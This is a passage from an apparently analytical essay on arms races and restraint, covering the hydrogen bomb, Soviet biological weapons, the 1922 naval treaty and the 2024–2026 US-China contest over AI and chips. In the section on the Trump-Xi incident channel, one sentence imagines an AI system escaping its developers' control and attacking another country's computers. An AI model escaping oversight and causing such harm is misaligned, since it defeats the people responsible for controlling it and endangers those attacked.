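Bundy overstated one point when he wrote that nobody had presented Truman with a different choice. On 9 November David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent the president a memorandum reporting that two advisers would hold back only if the Soviet Union did so too. In the same document Gordon Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners who opposed renunciation, recommended approaching Moscow secretly first and building the weapon only if that failed. A third commissioner, Henry Smyth, wanted new negotiations and pointed out that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.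 Truman therefore had several versions of the idea in writing, but he had no worked-out proposal, and neither government ever raised the subject with the other.

The means of checking a test ban already existed. Holloway (1996) describes how the Americans detected the 1949 Soviet test from a distance, three weeks before Truman announced it. Strauss had pressed for that detection system. McMahon doubted that it would recognise a hydrogen bomb, but in 1953 the Americans learned at once that a Soviet test was partly thermonuclear.

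### What would waiting have cost?

The two programmes ran as follows.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | | Government orders work on a hydrogen bomb |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman's decision | |
| 26 February 1950 | | Decree speeds up the programme |
| 1 November 1952 | "Mike" test, 10 megatons, too bulky for an aircraft | |
| 12 August 1953 | | Test of a 400-kiloton bomb, partly thermonuclear |
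| 1 March 1954 | "Bravo" test, 15 megatons | |
| 22 November 1955 | | First full hydrogen bomb test |

The Soviet Union was therefore nine months or three years behind, depending on whether one counts the bomb of August 1953. That bomb was about twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, but its design limited how powerful such a bomb could be. Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* notes that American experts had political as well as technical reasons for denying that it was a "true" hydrogen bomb. Strauss relied on the shorter gap when he claimed that following Oppenheimer's advice would have left the United States at Stalin's mercy.

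Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, tested that claim in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He supposed that the United States had held back in 1950 and the Soviet Union had not. The Americans would still have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which they tested in November 1952, so the Soviet bomb of August 1953 would have given Moscow no advantage. But it would have set off an American crash programme, which at the speed of the real one would have produced a Mike-sized explosion by April 1956. York thought it might have done so by September 1955.

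In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tested its full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States would then have been at most about five months behind, and turning a tested design into a large force takes several years. York thought the Soviet test would more likely have slipped to 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists had learned from the Mike explosion that a much better design was possible.

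Later evidence partly supports York. In *The Race Accelerates*, the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov writes that Stalin's police chief, Lavrenti Beria, reacted to Mike by demanding "every effort", and that Bravo convinced Soviet scientists that a better approach existed. They found it within weeks. But they had begun looking in 1952, before Mike, so York may have overestimated the delay. Espionage would not have made up for the missing tests. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a secret 1952 history in which the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that nearly every important assumption the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs knew had turned out to be wrong.

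York's argument matters for Bundy's because York estimated what the United States would lose if Moscow cheated. By the stag hunt rule, if a side would lose 1 by being cheated and gain 4 from mutual restraint, a one in five chance that the rival holds back is enough to justify restraint. McMahon thought the loss from being cheated was close to infinite. York thought it was small, mainly because the United States had about 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949 and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first.

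Bundy accepted York's technical case but disagreed about the politics. A president who had held back and then had to announce a Soviet hydrogen bomb would have suffered enormous political damage at home, and that was part of what Truman stood to lose by holding back.

### Would Stalin have matched it?

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Moscow would have seen a renunciation as "a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". Either way, he thought, the Soviet Union would have pressed on to exploit the mistake.

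Sakharov knew the programme and the people who ran it, but in 1950 he was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was writing decades later. The dates are stronger evidence for his view than his own testimony. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* shows that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948. Three months earlier, Fuchs had handed over documents about American research, and Soviet leaders took them as a sign that the United States might be making major advances, though the American work in fact had low priority. Fear may have set off the Soviet programme, but by late 1949 an American pledge would have had to persuade Stalin that research his spies had been reporting for four years had stopped.

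Stalin's officials did not believe good news easily. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Beria received a genuine British report on the atomic bomb in 1941 and suspected a trap, because the information from that group of spies seemed too good. The American lead in atomic bombs was another obstacle to mutual restraint. It made holding back fairly safe for the United States, but it also gave Stalin a reason to want a bigger weapon whatever the Americans did about the Super.

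Sakharov's testimony therefore counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example, but less against a test ban, which did not require either side to trust the other. Moscow did agree in 1963 to ban atmospheric tests, with no provision for inspection, although Stalin was dead by then and both countries already had the hydrogen bomb. Stalin probably would have refused a test ban, and Bundy never claimed otherwise. But the United States would have lost little by asking, since its scientists could have continued their calculations while they waited for a reply.

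### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. A few months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not make any of this conditional on a Soviet response. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable in battle, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that American research might show poorer countries how to acquire a cheap means of mass killing.

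The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and both superpowers joined it. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Soon after signing the convention, its leaders expanded the work and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

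In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield argues that Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics, assumed the Americans would cheat on the convention, and cheated at least partly in response. He offers no evidence of what the leaders assumed, and other testimony about it conflicts.

The best support comes from Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) he wrote that he had believed for years that the Americans had a secret programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other work. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report that accused the Americans, which suggests that some of them found the accusation useful whether or not it was true. Alibek's own belief seems to have been sincere,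 but he joined the Soviet programme after its expansion had begun, so his account cannot show why the leaders ordered the expansion.

Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled instead that the military had agreed to the convention because, without international controls, nobody would know if the Soviet Union broke it. Soviet biologists also stood to gain from weapons work. Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had crippled Soviet genetics for decades, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, won money for molecular biology by promising the leadership new weapons.

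### Did American deception feed the suspicion?

American agencies may have undermined Nixon's message. In the 1960s the FBI and the US Army used a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to pass false information to Soviet military intelligence about progress on a nerve gas. They hoped Soviet scientists would waste years trying to copy it. This operation concerned chemical weapons, which Nixon had not given up. But Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and arms control negotiator, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had run a similar deception about biological weapons, suggesting to the Soviets that a secret programme would survive the renunciation.

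If Garthoff was right, the United States was privately telling Moscow the opposite of what its president had said in public. The public record does not show how long such an operation lasted, who approved it or whether anyone on the Politburo believed it. In Shevchenko's account, the Soviet military had sufficient reason to continue even without the deception, which may have confirmed existing suspicions.

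The Americans broke Nixon's order in one known case, when the CIA kept a small store of toxins it should have destroyed. A Senate committee revealed this in 1975, about two years after the Soviet expansion began. The revelation therefore cannot have caused the expansion, though it would have helped anyone in Moscow who wanted to defend the programme.

The Soviet Union resisted inspections, although a government worried mainly about American cheating would have had good reason to want them. This is weak evidence against fear as the main motive, because Moscow resisted inspectors in almost every negotiation. The reference article *Arms Control* describes the usual pattern, in which the United States wanted inspection before disarmament and the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. Fear of American cheating probably helped the programme to last, but it remains unproven that this fear was the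 main reason the programme expanded.

### The battleship treaty of 1922

The naval powers had more success. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building large new battleships, mostly because the others were. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, 15 of them still under construction. He then listed the British and Japanese ships he thought should be scrapped too. The three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty the following February.

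| Country | Ratio | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the treaty also stopped the building of new battleships for ten years and limited each later one to 35,000 tons.

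The cost of the naval race made the agreement possible. The navy took about a third of the Japanese government's budget, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, saw that his country would lose an unlimited race against American industry. He preferred a fleet 60 per cent the size of America's to the smaller share Japan could expect without a treaty. His delegation asked for 70 per cent, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would settle for 60.

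Geography also helped. Fleets lost strength as they moved away from their bases, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan's smaller navy could therefore defend its home waters, while the American navy remained superior near its own coast. The treaty came close to Jervis's safest world, in which states can defend themselves without threatening each other. No ratio of fleets could have achieved this in the Anglo-German race, because the two countries faced each other across the North Sea.

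None of the five powers had to admit inspectors. A battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, and each government told the others when it started building one.

### How the treaty broke down

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the total number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so competition moved to cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set limits for all three types, but by then many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had forced the London treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the following year.

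In September 1931 Japanese troops seized Manchuria. Japan's leaders increasingly wanted to dominate China, and for that they needed a fleet that could keep the Americans away. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and a year later Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the treaty's size limit, behind screens that hid the hull.

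A supporter of the deterrence model could say that American restraint had encouraged Japan. Congress had left the navy below its treaty limits for much of the period, while Japan built almost everything it was allowed. But the race that followed went as Kato had feared. In 1940 Congress approved a fleet expansion of about 70 per cent, and Japanese admirals could see that their position would only get worse. The treaty limits had not satisfied Japan, but the American buildup did not deter it either, and the admirals' worsening position was one of their reasons for attacking in December 1941.

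### When a rival can believe it

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture reassures a rival if it is a costly signal, meaning one that a peaceful state would make and an aggressor would not. Suppose that gaining the rival's trust is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 15 to an aggressor, who could exploit it. If a peaceful state would lose 6 by scrapping part of its fleet and an aggressor would lose 20, only the peaceful state would do it, so the rival can tell that the state is peaceful. If either would lose only 1 by making a promise, both would make it and the rival would learn nothing. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose large cuts to Soviet forces in Europe after 1988 would have made little sense for a leader planning to attack.

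Hughes's offer to scrap unfinished warships was a costly signal, because the United States had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them and anyone could see whether it broke them up. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was much weaker evidence of restraint. His own advisers thought the weapons nearly useless, and a government that meant to cheat could have made the same announcement. Soviet officials also could not easily check what had replaced the old programme, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look alike from outside.

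A state with a large margin of safety can hold back more easily, but its restraint reveals less about its intentions because it is risking less. Truman would have faced this problem too, since a country with 170 atomic bombs was not risking much by declining to build the hydrogen bomb. Checking from a distance can partly make up for a weak signal, because the rival then needs less trust. Such checks worked for battleships and would have worked for hydrogen bomb tests, but they could not have worked for biological weapons.

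Verification could not change a rival's aims, as Japan's conduct after 1931 showed, but it gave the other powers time to react. The Washington treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, and Britain used that time to design new battleships. It laid down the first two on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired.

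## Is fear driving the United States and China to race for advanced AI?

Historians can check the fears of 1909 or 1942 against both sides' archives. The archives on AI are closed, so judgments about the present contest have to rely on laws, plans, speeches and company announcements. These are good evidence of what the American and Chinese governments have done but weaker evidence of why, because officials who want bigger budgets or fewer rules may talk of a race whether or not they fear losing one.

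### What Washington has said and done

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most direct official call for a race. Rendall and colleagues report that it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission can only advise Congress, which created no such programme. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research at the government's laboratories.

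The Trump administration published its AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. In the introduction, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. This is close to offensive realism, but the plan's measures are more ordinary. Most would loosen regulation, speed up permits for data centres or help American companies sell AI to allies. A few concern safety, including research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

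The plan reflects ambition as much as fear of attack. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain both economically and militarily. American intelligence agencies expressed fear more directly in March 2025, when they judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But losing influence is a much smaller danger than a German atomic bomb, which Szilard feared in 1939.

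Trump's remarks on AI in 2026 were mixed. In September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

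A leader who thinks the shared danger is a hoax has no reason to value mutual restraint for its safety, so for him the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. He also attached a condition to guardrails. China could accept limits that left neither country far behind, but in September, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. No agreement between equals could preserve that leadership, just as no naval treaty could have given both Britain and Germany the superior fleet.

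The word "superintelligence" has also become poor evidence of American intentions. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that his government would use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in all official documents, so an American official who uses the term may now be referring to any AI system, including a chatbot.

### What Beijing has said and done

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months earlier Google's AlphaGo program had beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese champion of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Americans in turn treated the Chinese plan as a warning. In 2021 a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress that China could overtake the United States in AI within a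 decade.

More recent Chinese policy is mainly about using AI. Under the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the State Council wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 in key sectors, including industry, consumer services and public administration. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That July he complained that provinces all wanted the same few projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province needed to develop them. A leader who thought AI would soon decide who ruled the world might have worried less about duplication.

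Other statements fit the opposite reading. In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged China to take the initiative in developing it. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so it is unclear from this statement how ambitious the leadership is.

Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years,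 and Wu said it would spend more.

Wu told customers and investors about superintelligence as a product, not as a way to dominate the United States. But American companies that seek AGI also talk about its benefits for customers, so if their aims are evidence that the United States is racing, Alibaba's are evidence that China is too.

### How would a race differ from ordinary competition?

A government is racing if it would slow down when its rival dropped out. Countries can compete without racing, just as a carmaker would keep improving its cars for its customers even if its competitor went bankrupt. Nobody can directly observe what a government would do without its rival, but some behaviour makes little sense except in a race. A racing government might fund projects that no customer would pay for, gather scarce chips and scientists into one project, hide its progress, refuse to sell its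 rival anything useful, or accept dangers it would otherwise avoid.

| Possible sign of a race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| State crash programme for AGI | Recommended in 2024 but not created | None publicly known |
| Spending | Very large, mostly by private companies | Smaller, with strong state support for chips |
| Secrecy | Leading companies keep their best models' designs to themselves | Companies let anyone download many of their best models |
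| Refusal to trade | Bans the best AI chips but has allowed sales of weaker ones | Has restricted exports of critical minerals |
| Less caution for the sake of speed | Officials cite China as a reason to avoid regulation | Officials call for both faster adoption and human control |

The AI competition between the United States and China doesn't look much like the race for the atomic bomb in 1942. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also think American sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China show that Washington has not raced consistently.

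Spending is harder to interpret, because commercial competition can drive it as well as fear. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, more than Alibaba had promised to spend over three years. If the expected demand appears, Microsoft would need most of that money to serve customers even if no Chinese company existed.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

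Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, most strongly denies that China is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree, finding that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

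That qualification matters because the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years. A crash programme for superintelligence would probably be harder to hide, because it would need many chips and a lot of electricity. Belfield's signs also point towards ordinary competition for now, since Chinese companies still publish models and technical papers. One small sign to the contrary is a Wall Street Journal report in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That could protect a secret project, but it could equally protect trade secrets or keep people from emigrating.

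China's shortage of chips makes all this evidence harder to interpret. A government might build fewer large AI systems than its rival because it does not want to race or because it cannot get enough chips. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. An emphasis on applications may likewise reflect a belief that AI matters most when people use it, or it may be a sensible response to having less computing power. Publishing models is also a good strategy for the side that is behind, since it attracts users and helps prevent a rival from controlling the market.

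Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. His argument addresses whether racing would benefit either country, but governments have raced for prizes that did not exist. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument addresses motive more directly.

On the public evidence, China is competing hard for AI leadership and even harder for independence from American chips, but the state is not sprinting to build superintelligence. That last claim is less certain, and it could quickly become outdated if the Chinese government merged its leading laboratories, gave one project most of the country's best chips, or stopped companies from publishing their models. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race might itself persuade Beijing to take such steps. An American who argued from the missile gap could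 reply that waiting for proof would be too late. But Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States, because they can read the 2024 commission's recommendation and the Action Plan's introduction.

### Are chip controls a spiral?

Training and running advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of these, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them with equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. China has leverage of its own because it refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, electric motors and many weapons.

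| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | | Creates a state chip fund and aims to make 70 per cent of key components at home by 2025 |
| May 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei | |
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment | |
| July 2023 | | Announces licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tightens the chip rules | Three days later, announces controls on graphite |
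| December 2024 | Restricts high-speed memory and adds 140 companies to a trade blacklist | The next day, bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and restricts a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Ten days later, greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
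| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
| December 2025 | Agrees to allow sales of the H200 | |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of its chips from abroad | |

The sequence of steps looks like a spiral, and each government has described its own as defensive. The American Commerce Department said in 2022 that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. China's commerce ministry said in October 2025 that foreign buyers had passed rare earths on for military use. Each government described the other's controls as hostile. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. When China widened its rare-earth controls, Trump accused it of holding the world captive. Nicholson had applied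 "defensive" and "offensive" to railways in much the same way.

An export ban works by holding the other side back, whereas a battleship or a railway may alarm the neighbours only as a side effect. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, was open about this three weeks before the 2022 controls. He said the United States had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese officials could therefore feel threatened without misreading American intentions. The American motive could still be fear, since a government may try to weaken a rival only because it expects to be attacked. But explaining that motive would not have reassured Beijing much, because the policy would harm China just as much whatever the reason for it.

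The order of events also limits how much the controls can explain. China was subsidising chipmakers and setting targets for domestic production years before 2022, just as the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme began before Truman's decision. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips. A Chinese AI company had little interest in using an inferior substitute while it could freely buy Nvidia's best products, but much more once it might lose its supplier at any moment.

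The United States has also loosened the controls. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Almost a year later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

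Loosening the controls did not bring Chinese customers back, which suggests that Chinese policy was not simply a response to them. But China may still have been acting out of fear, because selling the H200 was, in Kydd's terms, a poor signal of restraint. The sales earned the United States money, and a president could stop them in a day. A peaceful government would make such an offer, but so would one that wanted to keep China dependent, and Lutnick had said publicly that dependence was the goal.

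American officials have their own reasons for distrust. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The chip rule of 16 November 2026 targeted another way around the controls, renting American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. The department saw the rule as closing a loophole in an existing policy, but in Beijing it must have looked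 like another step in the series, especially as it came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

Washington and Beijing interpreted the 2025 truce differently, and each could still reimpose trade restrictions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. The Chinese commerce ministry announced only that it was suspending the October measures for a year, and it kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April.

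The United States and China have responded to each other's moves on chips as rivals do in a security spiral, but their aims also conflict. The United States wants to stay ahead, China does not want to depend on a rival, and better communication would not make those aims compatible. Fear becomes a stronger motive for each side as the other gains leverage. After 2022 China had clear evidence that the United States would use its control of chips, and after October 2025 the United States had equally clear evidence that China would use its control of rare earths.

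### Do companies promote the race to avoid regulation?

Another explanation is that the race is partly a sales pitch. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. Abiri quotes OpenAI and Google's responses to a request for advice on the Action Plan. OpenAI warned the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would determine. OpenAI also used the security argument in a dispute with publishers, saying that if American companies could not train models on copyrighted material while Chinese ones could, "the race for AI is effectively over".

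Politicians use the same reasoning. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned about authoritarian regimes using stolen AI. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China.

Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry and compare it with earlier cases in which people with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's use of the missile gap is a familiar precedent. Rendall and colleagues also cite *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, which describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race.

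A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, as Dawson's accurate report from Danzig showed. A better test is which policies governments adopt when the companies' interests and the logic of a race favor different ones.

The two favor the same policy on regulation, so they are hard to separate. The companies have not always won. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation from the bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, again arguing that the United States was in a race.

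The US government and Nvidia have different interests on chips. A government following Nvidia's interests would not have banned its best products from a huge market. The controls have cost the company billions of dollars, including a $4.5 billion charge over unsold H20 chips in 2025. Fear of China's military can explain why two presidents imposed the restrictions, and lobbying by chipmakers cannot. Lobbying better explains the exceptions. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, campaigned against the controls and told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. A month later Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Anthropic, by contrast, has used the rivalry with China to argue for stricter chip controls. Companies can cite the race to argue for or against selling chips to China, and they tend to prefer the argument that suits their business.

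Abiri leaves open whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help if it were. He finds that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow companies down substantially. The third is that moving faster brings more security, whereas he expects weaker oversight to spread dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, to everyone.

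His first reply is less decisive if a lead lasts only months, because a rule that delays development by a few months could forfeit it, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think a few months could matter enormously. His second has limited evidence behind it, since most research on how regulation affects innovation deals with environmental rules, as he acknowledges. The third is stronger because it does not depend on who is ahead. A rule requiring better security would help the United States in a race by making its companies' models harder to steal through Chinese cyberattacks.

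Lobbying probably explains much of the prominence of the claim that the United States and China are racing for advanced AI, and some of that claim's effect on regulation. But it does not explain the chip controls, which are the most costly policy the United States has justified by citing the race.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

The two governments have also discussed AI with each other, beginning with a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026.

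At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists assembled by Stanford saw only an "uncertain promise" in the new channels for dialogue.

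Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September, after teams from both countries had held preparatory talks on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the Chinese account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI. But both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

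On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. The United States had also refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but China had signed it, so China's absence this time is harder to explain. The two governments had already agreed to warn each other about incidents, so their absence shows little about whether they want to cooperate. It does show that they prefer to deal with each other directly, and it means the agreement binds neither of the two leading AI powers.

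The leaders were warm in public at their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved. Bessent said the two men had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

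A pledge to keep humans involved is a weak signal by Kydd's standard. A government gives up little by making one, because few generals want a machine to start a war without them, and no outsider can check whether an officer really considered an attack or approved what a computer recommended. China's calls for global rules are weak signals too. The side that is behind usually gains from limits on the leader, so it would ask for them whether it was cautious or ambitious.

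The incident channel may be more useful, because it does not depend on either side's good intentions. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, both governments would want a quick way to show that nobody had ordered the attack. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail, since each country benefits if whoever develops advanced AI first knows how to control it.

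Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also have no agreed way to verify any limit they might want to set on AI. Data centres and chips are easier to count than software, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips would therefore work best in the next few years, when the United States and China are also trying hardest to gain an advantage in chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a decision on tariffs is already pending.

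## Is fear driving the race between AI companies?

American AI companies, unlike the United States and China, have a government above them, which is roughly the remedy Hobbes proposed for fear among individuals. Courts enforce their contracts, and Congress could order all of them to slow down at the same time. A company that falls behind may lose its investors' money, but no competitor can invade it. Companies therefore ought to have less reason than states to race out of fear.

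Congress has not limited how capable an AI system may be, and competition law may prevent companies from agreeing on a limit themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants the government's help with them. Some founders also believed that AGI would be a controlling technology. A company that owned one might no longer have to obey the government, so its rivals could not count on the law to protect them.

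A company may hurry because it fears losing customers or because it fears what a competitor would do with AGI, but only the second fear creates a security dilemma.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

The best evidence of OpenAI's early motives is private email from before it had anything to sell. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and both sides have made old emails public.

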